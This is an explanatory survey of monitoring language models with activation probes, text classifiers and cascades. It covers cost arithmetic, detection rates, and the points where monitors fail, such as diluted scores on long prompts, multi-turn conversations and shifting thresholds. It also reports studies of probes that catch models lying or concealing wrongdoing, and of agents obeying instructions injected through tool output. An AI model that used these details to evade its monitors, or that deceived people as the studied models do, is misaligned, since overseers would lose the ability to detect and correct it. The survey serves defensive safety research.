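Every error the reviewer missed was in a figure it had not looked up. Telling the reviewer to treat the drafter's track record as unverified hardly helped. In a separate test with true error rates, the reviewer looked up either all nine figures or none in 96% of reviews. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) predicts a similar jump for people. In its mathematical model, a small change in a worker's or an AI's ability can make the worker switch abruptly from checking the AI's output to accepting it unchecked. Lijo's experiment can't confirm this for people, because the reviewer was following costs written into its prompt.

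The audit rule also assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, the operator needs about 440 clean audits instead of 352, and if they catch only 60%, about 590. This matters if explanations make auditors faster but less alert. An operator who doesn't know that the auditors now miss 40% of errors would stop after 352 clean audits, when the true error rate could still be 1.4%, well above the level at which skipping review makes sense.

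## How much cheaper is a monitor that reads a model's activations?

A person takes about half a minute to several minutes to check a single AI answer, so a service that handles millions of conversations a day can't have people read them all. It needs an automatic monitor to pick out the few that deserve a closer look. One option is a text monitor, a second language model that reads each conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of the service if the monitor is as capable as the model it monitors. A probe on the model's activations costs far less, but the savings depend on what the probe replaces and what happens to the cases it flags.

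### The activations already exist

In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, each layer produces 8,192 activations per token, whether or not anyone monitors the model. A linear probe that reads one layer needs two operations per activation, or about 16,000 per token. A text monitor with 8 billion weights has to process the same token from scratch, at roughly two operations per weight. This takes 16 billion operations, about a million times as many as the probe.

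*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) bases its main result on this comparison. The ratio depends on the size of the text monitor. By the same arithmetic, a probe uses about 120,000 times less compute than a monitor with 1 billion weights and 8.5 million times less than one with 70 billion.

A millionfold reduction in a monitor's computation has a much smaller effect on the total, because a small text monitor already needs little computation compared with the model it monitors. Llama-3.3-70B needs about 140 billion operations per token, so a monitor with 8 billion weights adds roughly 11%, which is all that replacing it with a probe would save.

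The comparison also leaves out training. McKenzie and colleagues needed up to two hours on one graphics processor to train a probe once the activations were stored. Fine-tuning the text monitor with 8 billion weights took about as long on a faster chip. The probe therefore saves computation when it is run rather than when it is trained.

### From token scores to one verdict

A probe gives each token t a score, sₜ = w·xₜ + b, but the operator needs one decision for the whole conversation. The table compares four ways to combine the scores of n tokens, using two invented conversations of 1,000 tokens each. In the harmful one, ten tokens in a row score 4 and the rest score −1. In the harmless one, one token scores 6 and the rest score −1. The monitor flags any conversation with a combined score above 0.

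| Method | Formula | Harmful conversation | Harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | largest sₜ | 4 | 6 |
| Rolling window | largest average of T neighbouring scores (here T = 10) | 4 | −0.3 |
| Attention | a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ | 2.0 | −0.99 |

The mean score misses the harmful passage because 990 ordinary tokens outweigh it, and the maximum score raises a false alarm over one word. The rolling window handles both cases correctly because ten suspicious tokens in a row are better evidence than one.

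An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It has a second vector of weights, q, and computes

aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / (exp(q·x₁) + … + exp(q·xₙ)).

The weights aₜ add up to 1. In the example, q·xₜ is 5 for the ten harmful tokens and 0 for all others, so those ten tokens get 60% of the weight.

No method is best for every kind of text. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, taking the mean worked nearly as well as attention, probably because the property they wanted to detect depended on the whole conversation. Using only the last token consistently worked badly. Even with the attention probe, a single word could cause a false alarm. The probe flagged a question about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

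### Good ranking, many misses

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which the model's answer could lead to serious harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labelled the test data, which included medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations in which a model used tools. The researchers dropped cases that GPT-4o found ambiguous, so the test was easier than real traffic would be.

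The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of text monitors with 8 to 12 billion weights. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. The researchers conclude that neither is good enough to be used alone when a false alarm directly affects a user.

Probes improved when they were trained on the kind of text they would monitor in use. As few as 32 labelled examples clearly helped, and with more examples the probe outperformed a 70-billion-parameter text monitor that was prompted but not fine-tuned. The researchers didn't fine-tune any text monitor on the same examples, so part of this gain may come from the data rather than from reading activations.

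### What a 1% false-positive rate costs

Suppose each monitor screens a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. At these success rates, the probe catches 43 of the harmful exchanges and the text monitor catches 55. Each also raises 9,999 false alarms, 1% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. If a person spends two minutes on each false alarm, the review takes about 333 hours for either monitor.

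At prices invented for illustration, computation is a small part of the cost of monitoring. If each exchange has 500 tokens, a text monitor with 70 billion weights needs 7 × 10¹⁹ operations to read all million exchanges. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would take about 49 hours, which costs around $150 at $3 an hour. Reviewers paid $30 an hour would cost $10,000. An operator who chose the probe instead of the text monitor would save about $150 and miss 12 more harmful exchanges.

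So when people review every flag, even a small gain in accuracy is worth more than the probe's savings on computing. The probe becomes attractive when a program handles most of its flags, or when conversations are so long that reading them again is expensive.

### A comparison on equal terms

Guan and colleagues compared probes with text monitors. They used 20,000 labelled answers to train four probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights, and to fine-tune a smaller language model as a text monitor. They also included Qwen3Guard, a ready-made text monitor with 4 billion weights. After setting each monitor's threshold to give about 1% false alarms on a separate sample, they tested all the monitors on 829 new answers from Qwen2.5-32B, 346 of them harmful.

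| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful answers caught | False alarms | Operations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 2.3 million |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% | 4.5 million |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% | 7.0 trillion |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% | 3.4 trillion |

The rolling-window probe and the fine-tuned text monitor had similar AUROCs and caught the same share of harmful answers, but the probe wrongly flagged about 33 of the 483 harmless answers, while the text monitor flagged one. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample used to set the thresholds had only 51 harmless answers, too few to measure a rate of 1%.

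The probe did better when the monitors had to judge answers while the model was still writing them. With new thresholds for this task, the rolling-window probe raised false alarms on 1.7% of harmless answers, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3Guard. The probe caught slightly fewer harmful answers (91% against 95%) and caught them later, typically 14% of the way through the answer, compared with 3% for Qwen3Guard.

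The rolling-window probe needed about 750,000 times fewer operations than Qwen3Guard, but only because Qwen2.5-32B had written the answers, so its activations were already available. When Guan and colleagues monitored smaller models, they reran each answer through Qwen2.5-32B, which by their count took about eight times as much computation as Qwen3Guard. The probes also became less accurate. On answers from a reasoning model with 4 billion weights, the rolling-window probe had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.955 for the fine-tuned text monitor.

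When the researchers used monitors to block harmful answers from a small model, Qwen3Guard let fewer attacks succeed than the probe did (1.9% against 2.9%) and had fewer false alarms. To use a probe, a customer with only black-box access to a model would have to rerun everything through an open one, and a text monitor would be cheaper and better.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a text monitor

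An operator can get most of a text monitor's accuracy at a fraction of its cost by combining it with a probe in a cascade. If p is the probe's score, the cascade uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If p ≤ τ₁, it accepts the exchange as harmless.
- If τ₁ < p < τ₂, it sends the exchange to the text monitor, which decides.
- If p ≥ τ₂, it treats the exchange as harmful.

The average cost per exchange is

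C = c(probe) + d · c(text monitor),

where d is the share of exchanges that the probe defers to the text monitor. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the cascade is about 1/d times as cheap as running the text monitor on everything.

The cascade can also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, suppose the probe passes on 90 of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones. The text monitor flags 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The cascade would then catch 81 harmful exchanges and raise about 500 false alarms, which would take 17 hours to review. The text monitor alone would catch 90 but raise 9,999 false alarms, which would take 333 hours. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the text monitor is more likely to flag a harmless exchange if the probe has wrongly passed it on.

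How much a cascade saves depends on how often the probe's score is inconclusive. McKenzie and colleagues deferred the cases closest to the middle of the probe's ranking and averaged the two monitors' scores. They had to defer about 40% of cases to match a fine-tuned text monitor with 8 billion weights, which made monitoring only two and a half times cheaper. Half of their test cases were high-stakes, though, and a probe can probably clear a much larger share of real traffic, where nearly everything is harmless.

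### Which Gemini cascade is fifty times cheaper?

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their results have informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Their probes first pass the activations through a small neural network, so they cost more to run than linear probes, but still less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

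The researchers compared monitors by a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text monitor, had an error of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the probe they selected and 6.18% for a simple mean probe. But when a false alarm counted fifty times as much as a missed attack, the selected probe did better than Flash, with an error of 0.88% compared with 1.32%.

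Combining the selected probe with Flash gave a lower error than either alone. The researchers report that one such cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. They say in one place that the cascade with the lowest error defers 8% of queries, and in another that it defers about 3%. By the formula, deferring 8% makes the cascade about 12 times cheaper than Flash, and deferring 3% makes it about 33 times cheaper. A fiftyfold saving requires deferring about 2%.

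The fiftyfold figure therefore probably comes from a cheaper setting that still beats Flash but doesn't reach the lowest possible error. The formula is only approximate here, since long queries cost more than short ones. The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the results support "about as accurate as Flash and much cheaper" better than "more accurate than Flash".

### Probes that fail on long prompts

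Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, such as several codebases pasted together. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
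| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The failures follow from the formulas. In the invented conversation of 1,000 tokens, the attention probe gave the ten harmful tokens 60% of the weight, and the combined score was 2.0. In a conversation of a million tokens, the same ten get only 0.15% of the weight, and the score falls to −0.99. Each harmful token still counts 148 times as much as an ordinary one, but there are now about 100,000 ordinary tokens for every harmful one.

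Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If one harmless token in ten million scores above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and a prompt of a million tokens has a chance of almost 10%.

The selected probe combines the two ideas by computing an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then taking the highest of these averages. Ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage's score, and one odd token has less influence than it would if the probe took the maximum over single tokens. Although the probe was trained only on short prompts, it missed fewer harmful long prompts than Flash did.

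Training on long prompts also solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. A better formula achieved nearly the same result without the extra expense.

Other differences between training and use remain a problem. The selected probe missed 26% of harmful conversations that developed over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. An operator who tested a probe only on single short questions would overestimate how well it works on long inputs and on conversations with several turns.

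### What production systems cost

Anthropic guards its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, language models trained to recognise requests and answers related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation, described in 2025, added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The company says the new system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

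*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reached that result. Anthropic first replaced separate classifiers for prompts and answers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with its prompt. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more. Anthropic then added a smaller language model as a first stage. In the final version, a linear probe replaced the smaller model. The table gives costs relative to the first generation.

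| System | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Compared with the first generation, the final system uses about 29 times less compute. This is consistent with the overhead percentages, since 1/29 (3.5%) of the first generation's 23.7% overhead is 0.8%, or about 1%.

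The probe accounts for only part of the saving. Newer language models and more efficient software alone made the exchange classifier about three times cheaper. Adding the smaller language model as a first stage cut the cost by a further factor of 1.8, and replacing that model with a probe cut it by a factor of 8.

The probe helped so much mainly because it removed nearly all the cost of the first stage, which has to run on every exchange. In the earlier cascade, the first stage was a smaller language model that cost about a third as much as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the cascade formula, each exchange cost 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 of a full check, and most of that was the first stage. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so each exchange costs about 0.055 of a full check. This is 7.9 times less, which matches the reported saving.

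Anthropic's 1% figure is an estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, while the 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same monitor adds a larger percentage to the cost of running a smaller model, so the overhead on Sonnet may be above 1%.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on which figure is used for the first generation. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the side-by-side comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the drop is only about a third, because the first generation refused just 0.073% of requests, probably because they rebuilt it and chose new thresholds. The two intermediate systems in that comparison refused even less than the final one. The 0.05% is a share of all requests, not only harmless ones, though the two shares are nearly the same when harmful requests are rare. The system scored this traffic only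 in the background, a procedure known as shadow deployment.

At a rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges produce about 500 refusals, a twentieth as many as the false alarms in the example with a 1% rate. No one has to review the refusals, but some users with harmless questions get no answer.

The lower cost doesn't seem to have made the system easier to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, whereas they would have found about four at the first generation's rate. With so few cases, the improvement could be luck, and the paper's figures don't show whether the final system's rate differs from those of the two intermediate systems.

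In Google's Gemini cascade, a high enough probe score decides the outcome by itself, whereas Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange but can't refuse one alone. It passes suspicious exchanges to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Averaging makes sense if the probe picks up something that the classifier misses.

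The probe also has to judge an answer before it is complete, although the labels used in training describe whole exchanges. An exchange that turns harmful near the end may begin in exactly the same way as a harmless one, so ordinary training would make the probe suspicious of innocent beginnings. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and give each position a weight proportional to exp(average score). The probe can then rate the beginning as harmless at almost no penalty, as long as it recognises the harmful part later. In use, the probe keeps a running average,

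eₜ = α · sₜ + (1 − α) · eₜ₋₁,

with α between 0 and 1, so it has to remember only one number from one token to the next.

### When text monitoring stays expensive

OpenAI also uses cascades, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the first stage of its 2025 systems as a fast topic classifier, which checks, for example, whether a conversation is about biology. OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring GPT-6 Astra's tool use, which is very different from Anthropic's 1%.

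The two companies are monitoring for different things. Anthropic's figure covers a narrow set of weapons topics, which a probe can rule out for most conversations. An agent that uses tools can misbehave in many ways, and its sessions are long. If the million exchanges in the earlier example had 100,000 tokens each instead of 500, the text monitor with 70 billion weights would cost about $57,000 instead of $150. That is more than it would cost to have people review the false alarms at two minutes each, although they would need longer for such sessions. A probe would save a substantial amount here, provided it still worked on long sessions and someone had trained it for each kind of misbehaviour.

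Text monitors may also become cheaper. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) propose a chip designed around a single small language model. They estimate that it would return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times as fast as Nvidia's B300. They work for the company that designed the chip, which has not yet been manufactured. If text monitors became that fast, operators would have less reason to accept a probe's extra misses and false alarms.

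## When do activations reveal more than the text does?

Many researchers hope that activations take little compute to read and also contain information that the text lacks. For example, when a model agrees with a user's opinion, the reply alone doesn't reveal whether the model would have disagreed with that opinion if the user had been more neutral. The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that monitoring text has structural limits and that reading a model's internals is more promising. If FAR.AI is wrong, the only advantage of probes is that they take little compute.

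Strictly speaking, activations contain nothing that isn't already in the text. A model with fixed weights computes its activations A from the text O that it has read, so A = f(O). If a monitor applies some rule h to the activations, the result h(f(O)) is also a rule applied to the text. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a study from Alibaba Cloud, writes this as

I(Y; A | O) = 0.

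Activations give an observer who has the full text no further information about an outcome such as whether the model will misbehave. This result assumes an observer with unlimited ability, as does the proof by Guo, Ustun and Hullman that explanations can't help an ideally rational decision-maker. The observer might have to reproduce the model's entire computation to match the activations. Ordinary text monitors don't do that, so a probe may still find something they miss. Activations can also help a monitor that sees only part of what the model read. Only experiments can show how often either of these happens.

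### The original computation and a replay

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor needs the computation that produced an answer in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* In their main task, a language model reads a post by someone who asks whether they behaved wrongly in a dispute. The user adds a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and the model answers with a single letter and no written reasoning. The researchers also ran each post without the hint. They kept the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, so the reply matched the hint whether or not the hint had changed it. The monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed the answer.

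The monitor is a small set of extra weights that the researchers attach to the model. It switches on after the conversation ends, reads the stored activations and answers a yes-or-no question. The researchers first checked that it could detect something absent from the text. They added a random vector to the activations in some conversations and subtracted it in others, and the monitor learned to distinguish the two cases.

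They then trained separate monitors on four versions of each conversation to predict what had happened in the original run. One monitor read the original activations. The others read activations from the same model processing a paraphrase, the exact text packed into a single message, or the exact text after a note explaining that it was a replay. The table gives AUROC.

| What the monitor used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
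|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Exact text, with a note | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Exact text, in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The monitor scored highest on the original computation for every model, but its AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than on the best altered version, which means it ranked at most 14 more pairs out of 1,000 correctly. For Gemma 4 12B, the lead over both exact-text versions could be due to chance. An operator who has the model's weights but saved only the transcripts could therefore run them through the model later and lose little accuracy.

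This doesn't show that a separate text monitor would do as well, because all the altered versions still used the same model's activations, and Oldfield and colleagues did not train an outside model on the text alone. The experiment measures only how much a monitor gains from the original run, not how much it gains from activations in general.

The "answer margin" in the table needs almost no access to the model's internals. It is the difference between two log-probabilities at the moment the model answers:

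ln p(other answer) − ln p(hinted answer).

If the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 55% and the other answer 45%, the margin is −0.2, and the hint may well have changed the model's answer. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the margin is −4.6, and the model would probably have given the same answer without the hint. The margin alone did better than the monitor trained on paraphrases for all four models, and for Qwen3-32B it came within about 0.01 of the monitor that read the original computation.

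The margin was less reliable in a second task, in which the model decided whether to accept a proposed change to a program and the data it retrieved contained a planted instruction to accept. With Qwen3-14B, the margin's AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.94 for the monitor of the original computation. With Gemma 4 12B, the margin scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance. For both models, monitoring the original computation beat monitoring the best altered version by about 0.01.

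The original computation seems to matter more than average for one group of posts. For 13% to 17% of the posts about disputes, paraphrasing changed the model's answer without a hint. All the monitors did worse on these posts, presumably because the model was close to undecided. The margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other posts. Monitors of the original computation did best, often by more than usual. An operator who cares most about borderline decisions may therefore gain more than 0.014 from monitoring the original computation.

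Every answer in both tasks was a choice between two letters. An agent that works for hours makes no single choice from which to calculate a margin, so Oldfield and colleagues caution that this baseline may not apply to such work.

### Competing with a capable reader

A probe can score well without revealing anything that a reader of the text would miss. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research trained probes to detect deceptive answers from Llama-3.3-70B, for example when the model concealed insider trading. The probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers at a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chats. The researchers still consider this insufficient for a robust defence. Someone who read the same conversations might also have caught many of the lies. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking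 Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), therefore propose judging such probes by how much they improve on a capable text monitor.

Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest in July 2026, allows a comparison between detectors with and without access to activations. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion weights. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a separate judge model with 9 billion weights. The white-box track also allowed access to the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the contest, reports an AUROC of 0.926 for its black-box detector and 0.945 for its white-box detector. The team that overtook it on the last day scored about 0.95 and 0.97, respectively.

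In EleutherAI's black-box detector, the judge answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then listed the factual claims in the reply and decided whether it was honest. For the white-box detector, the team asked the suspect model whether its reply had been honest and used the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The white-box detector used a probe only when a conversation involved tools and contained no claims the judge could check, so the probe may account for little of the 0.019 improvement. Each of the five linear probes the team tested ranked lies below honest answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

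The contest probably favoured text monitors, because many of the lies were false statements that the judge could check against its own knowledge. EleutherAI expects such checks to work less well on models with more knowledge than the judge, and on deception by omission.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) evaluated tools that describe activations in words. It found that a language model given only the input text could answer questions about the input as well as these tools could, and sometimes better. A description that seems to reveal a model's thoughts may therefore only repeat information from the input.

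Gao compared monitors of text, monitors of activations and combinations of the two. One task was to recognise high-stakes requests, using McKenzie and colleagues' data. Another was to predict whether a small model would refuse a request. A third was to predict whether an agent that had just read a malicious instruction in a tool's output would carry it out. The table gives the share of cases caught, with thresholds meant to allow at most 5% false alarms.

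| Task | Text monitor | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Word patterns | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Refusals | Word patterns and forecasts by a language model | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Malicious instructions | Word patterns, tool data and forecasts by a language model | 5% | 5% | 3% |

Adding activations helped most with high-stakes requests, where the text monitor was the simplest. The simplicity of that monitor probably explains much of the 26-point gain in the first row, because McKenzie and colleagues' fine-tuned text monitor caught more high-stakes requests than their best probe did at a 1% false-positive rate. It may not explain all of the gain, since the tasks also differ in other ways.

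### A good score and a useless alarm

The task with malicious instructions also shows that a probe with a high AUROC can miss the behavior it is meant to detect. Gao let the agent attempt each case up to ten times. One probe, which averaged the activations over all tokens, had an AUROC of 0.92 across the individual attempts. But at the threshold for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once.

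For example, suppose 40 harmful tasks all score 0.80, 92 harmless tasks score lower, and 8 harmless tasks score 0.90. Each harmful task outranks 92 of the 100 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that allows at most five false alarms has to be at least 0.90, so it misses every harmful task.

Another problem is what counts as one false alarm. An operator who interrupts a task pays for the interruption once per task, but a monitor may get many chances to raise an alarm during that task. If each of n attempts has a false-positive rate of p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

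1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5% and n = 10, this is 40%.

The operator can avoid this by setting the threshold with whole tasks, but needs at least 59 independent harmless ones to be 95% confident that the threshold gives at most 5% false alarms. The calculation is the same as for the clean audits that would justify skipping review. In a fourth experiment, with an agent that used a web browser, the probe's AUROC was 0.87, but Gao had only 23 harmless tasks for setting the threshold, too few to justify one even for 10% false alarms.

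A threshold can also fail because the harmless tasks change. In the experiment with malicious instructions, the main activation monitor's threshold was set to give false alarms on 10% of harmless cases, but it gave them on 14 of 75, or 18.7%. A rate this high would be very unlikely if the new tasks resembled those used to set the threshold.

Reading text instead would not have solved these problems. The text monitor caught only 2 of the 38 cases at the stricter threshold and raised false alarms on 20% of harmless cases at the looser one. The experiment used one small model and one kind of attack, and it had two fewer harmful cases than the minimum Gao had set. Counting ten attempts together makes sense only for systems that retry their tasks.

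### Do features with names make better detectors?

An ordinary probe can use any combination of thousands of activations, so it can fit accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is less able to fit such patterns. If those features represent concepts people can name, the probe might also work better on unfamiliar data, in which case interpretability would make the monitor more accurate.

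Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They then asked whether an engineer who picks whichever method does best on validation data would get better test results if SAE probes were added to a set of five ordinary methods.

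With plenty of good data, the engineer would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy would have fallen slightly. The researchers had expected this, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations. They hoped for better results in four harder conditions:

- With little data, the probes learned from as few as two examples.
- With imbalanced data, as few as 5% of the examples belonged to one class.
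- With noisy labels, the researchers reversed up to half of the training labels.
- With a distribution shift, the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language.

SAE probes brought no average improvement in the first three conditions, and in the fourth they often did worse than ordinary probes. A feature that detected the phrase "living room" shows why. It worked almost perfectly on English sentences, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it responded only to the English words. A person who read its label, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to work in both languages.

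The choice of baseline could have reversed the conclusion. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of the tasks. SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, as an earlier Anthropic study had done, beat them on 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still read only the last token. Adding an attention probe, which can read the whole text, to the baseline cut the figure to 8.7%.

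Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, got similar results when they tried to detect harmful requests. They trained probes on some datasets and jailbreaks (texts meant to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. Probes that used five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on chat data helped, but the SAE probes still did worse than the linear probe. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

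The SAE's named features did help the DeepMind team find a fault in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests was detecting question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main test, so the discovery also benefited the ordinary probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI texts, in which the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They first noticed it through an SAE feature, but later also found it with an ordinary probe, by running the probe on other text and looking at where it responded most strongly. The SAE mainly made the search easier, because its features already had descriptions.

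### How much of this could random features do?

Researchers often justify SAEs by showing that people can name their features and that single features can detect concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether SAEs with random parts would pass the same tests.

An SAE uses one weight matrix, W, to compute features from the activations and another, D, to rebuild the activations from the features. In one baseline, the researchers filled D with random directions and trained only the other parameters. In another, they did the same with W. In a third, training could change the directions in D, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, an angle of at most 37 degrees.

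When the researchers used a single feature to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story, an SAE with fixed random directions was right 70% of the time at one setting, the same as a fully trained SAE. Fixing W instead gave 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The SAEs had more than 70,000 features, so some would match almost any concept by chance. Features in the version with the 37-degree limit had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 after full training. The score measures how well a language model can predict where a feature will be active from the feature's description.

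The comparison is weaker evidence against trained SAEs than it first appears. The third baseline could still learn a lot, because a direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and also have one of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that starting point. The stricter baselines were clearly worse on other tests. For example, one kind of trained SAE reproduced 85% of the variation in the activations, compared with 58% when the directions were fixed.

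Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features to test whether SAEs would find them. In the more realistic version, all four kinds of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly those that appeared most often. The fourth found 43%. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the usual tests rather than of SAEs.

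### Was probing a fair test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the DeepMind team's conclusions. Marks expects even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts that people understand, and if they don't, that counts against interpretability more generally. Marks also argues that an ordinary probe isn't really an interpretability method if people use it only as a classifier and never study the direction it finds. By that standard, most of the probes described here show the value of reading activations but not of understanding them.

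Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person look at the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. In an earlier experiment, Marks and others used a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies, relying partly on gender. They removed the gender-related features without needing any data that separated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the experiment less impressive, but thinks the approach could still help with problems that have no such simple fix.

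A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful requests is a task people care about, so doing worse than a simple probe still counts against SAEs. They also cited the growing number of failed applications and known defects. Both sides think SAEs are useful for suggesting hypotheses about data and models.

SAE probes have since done better in at least one commercial system. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a monitor that finds names, addresses and other personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the developers trained it only on artificial messages and tested it on real ones. SAE probes missed less personal information than ordinary or attention probes did, and Rakuten adopted them.

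Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The change from artificial to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies, the SAE had fewer features, and many of the messages were in Japanese. When the developers trained and tested on English alone, SAE probes did no better than ordinary ones. A small language model they fine-tuned on the same artificial messages matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and beat them when partial matches counted.

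Rakuten's monitor reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a separate model that processes the users' messages but doesn't answer them. Those activations can't reveal anything about how the agent reaches its answers. The text already contains what the monitor needs, and the activations represent it in a convenient form. The SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the developers asked the same Llama model to find the personal information.

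Other positive results are more limited. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that SAE features classified unfamiliar images better than raw activations, though training the SAEs on a standard image collection may have made the task easier. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changed how SAEs are trained, which substantially improved probes on SAE features when tested on unfamiliar data, but probes on raw activations were still better.

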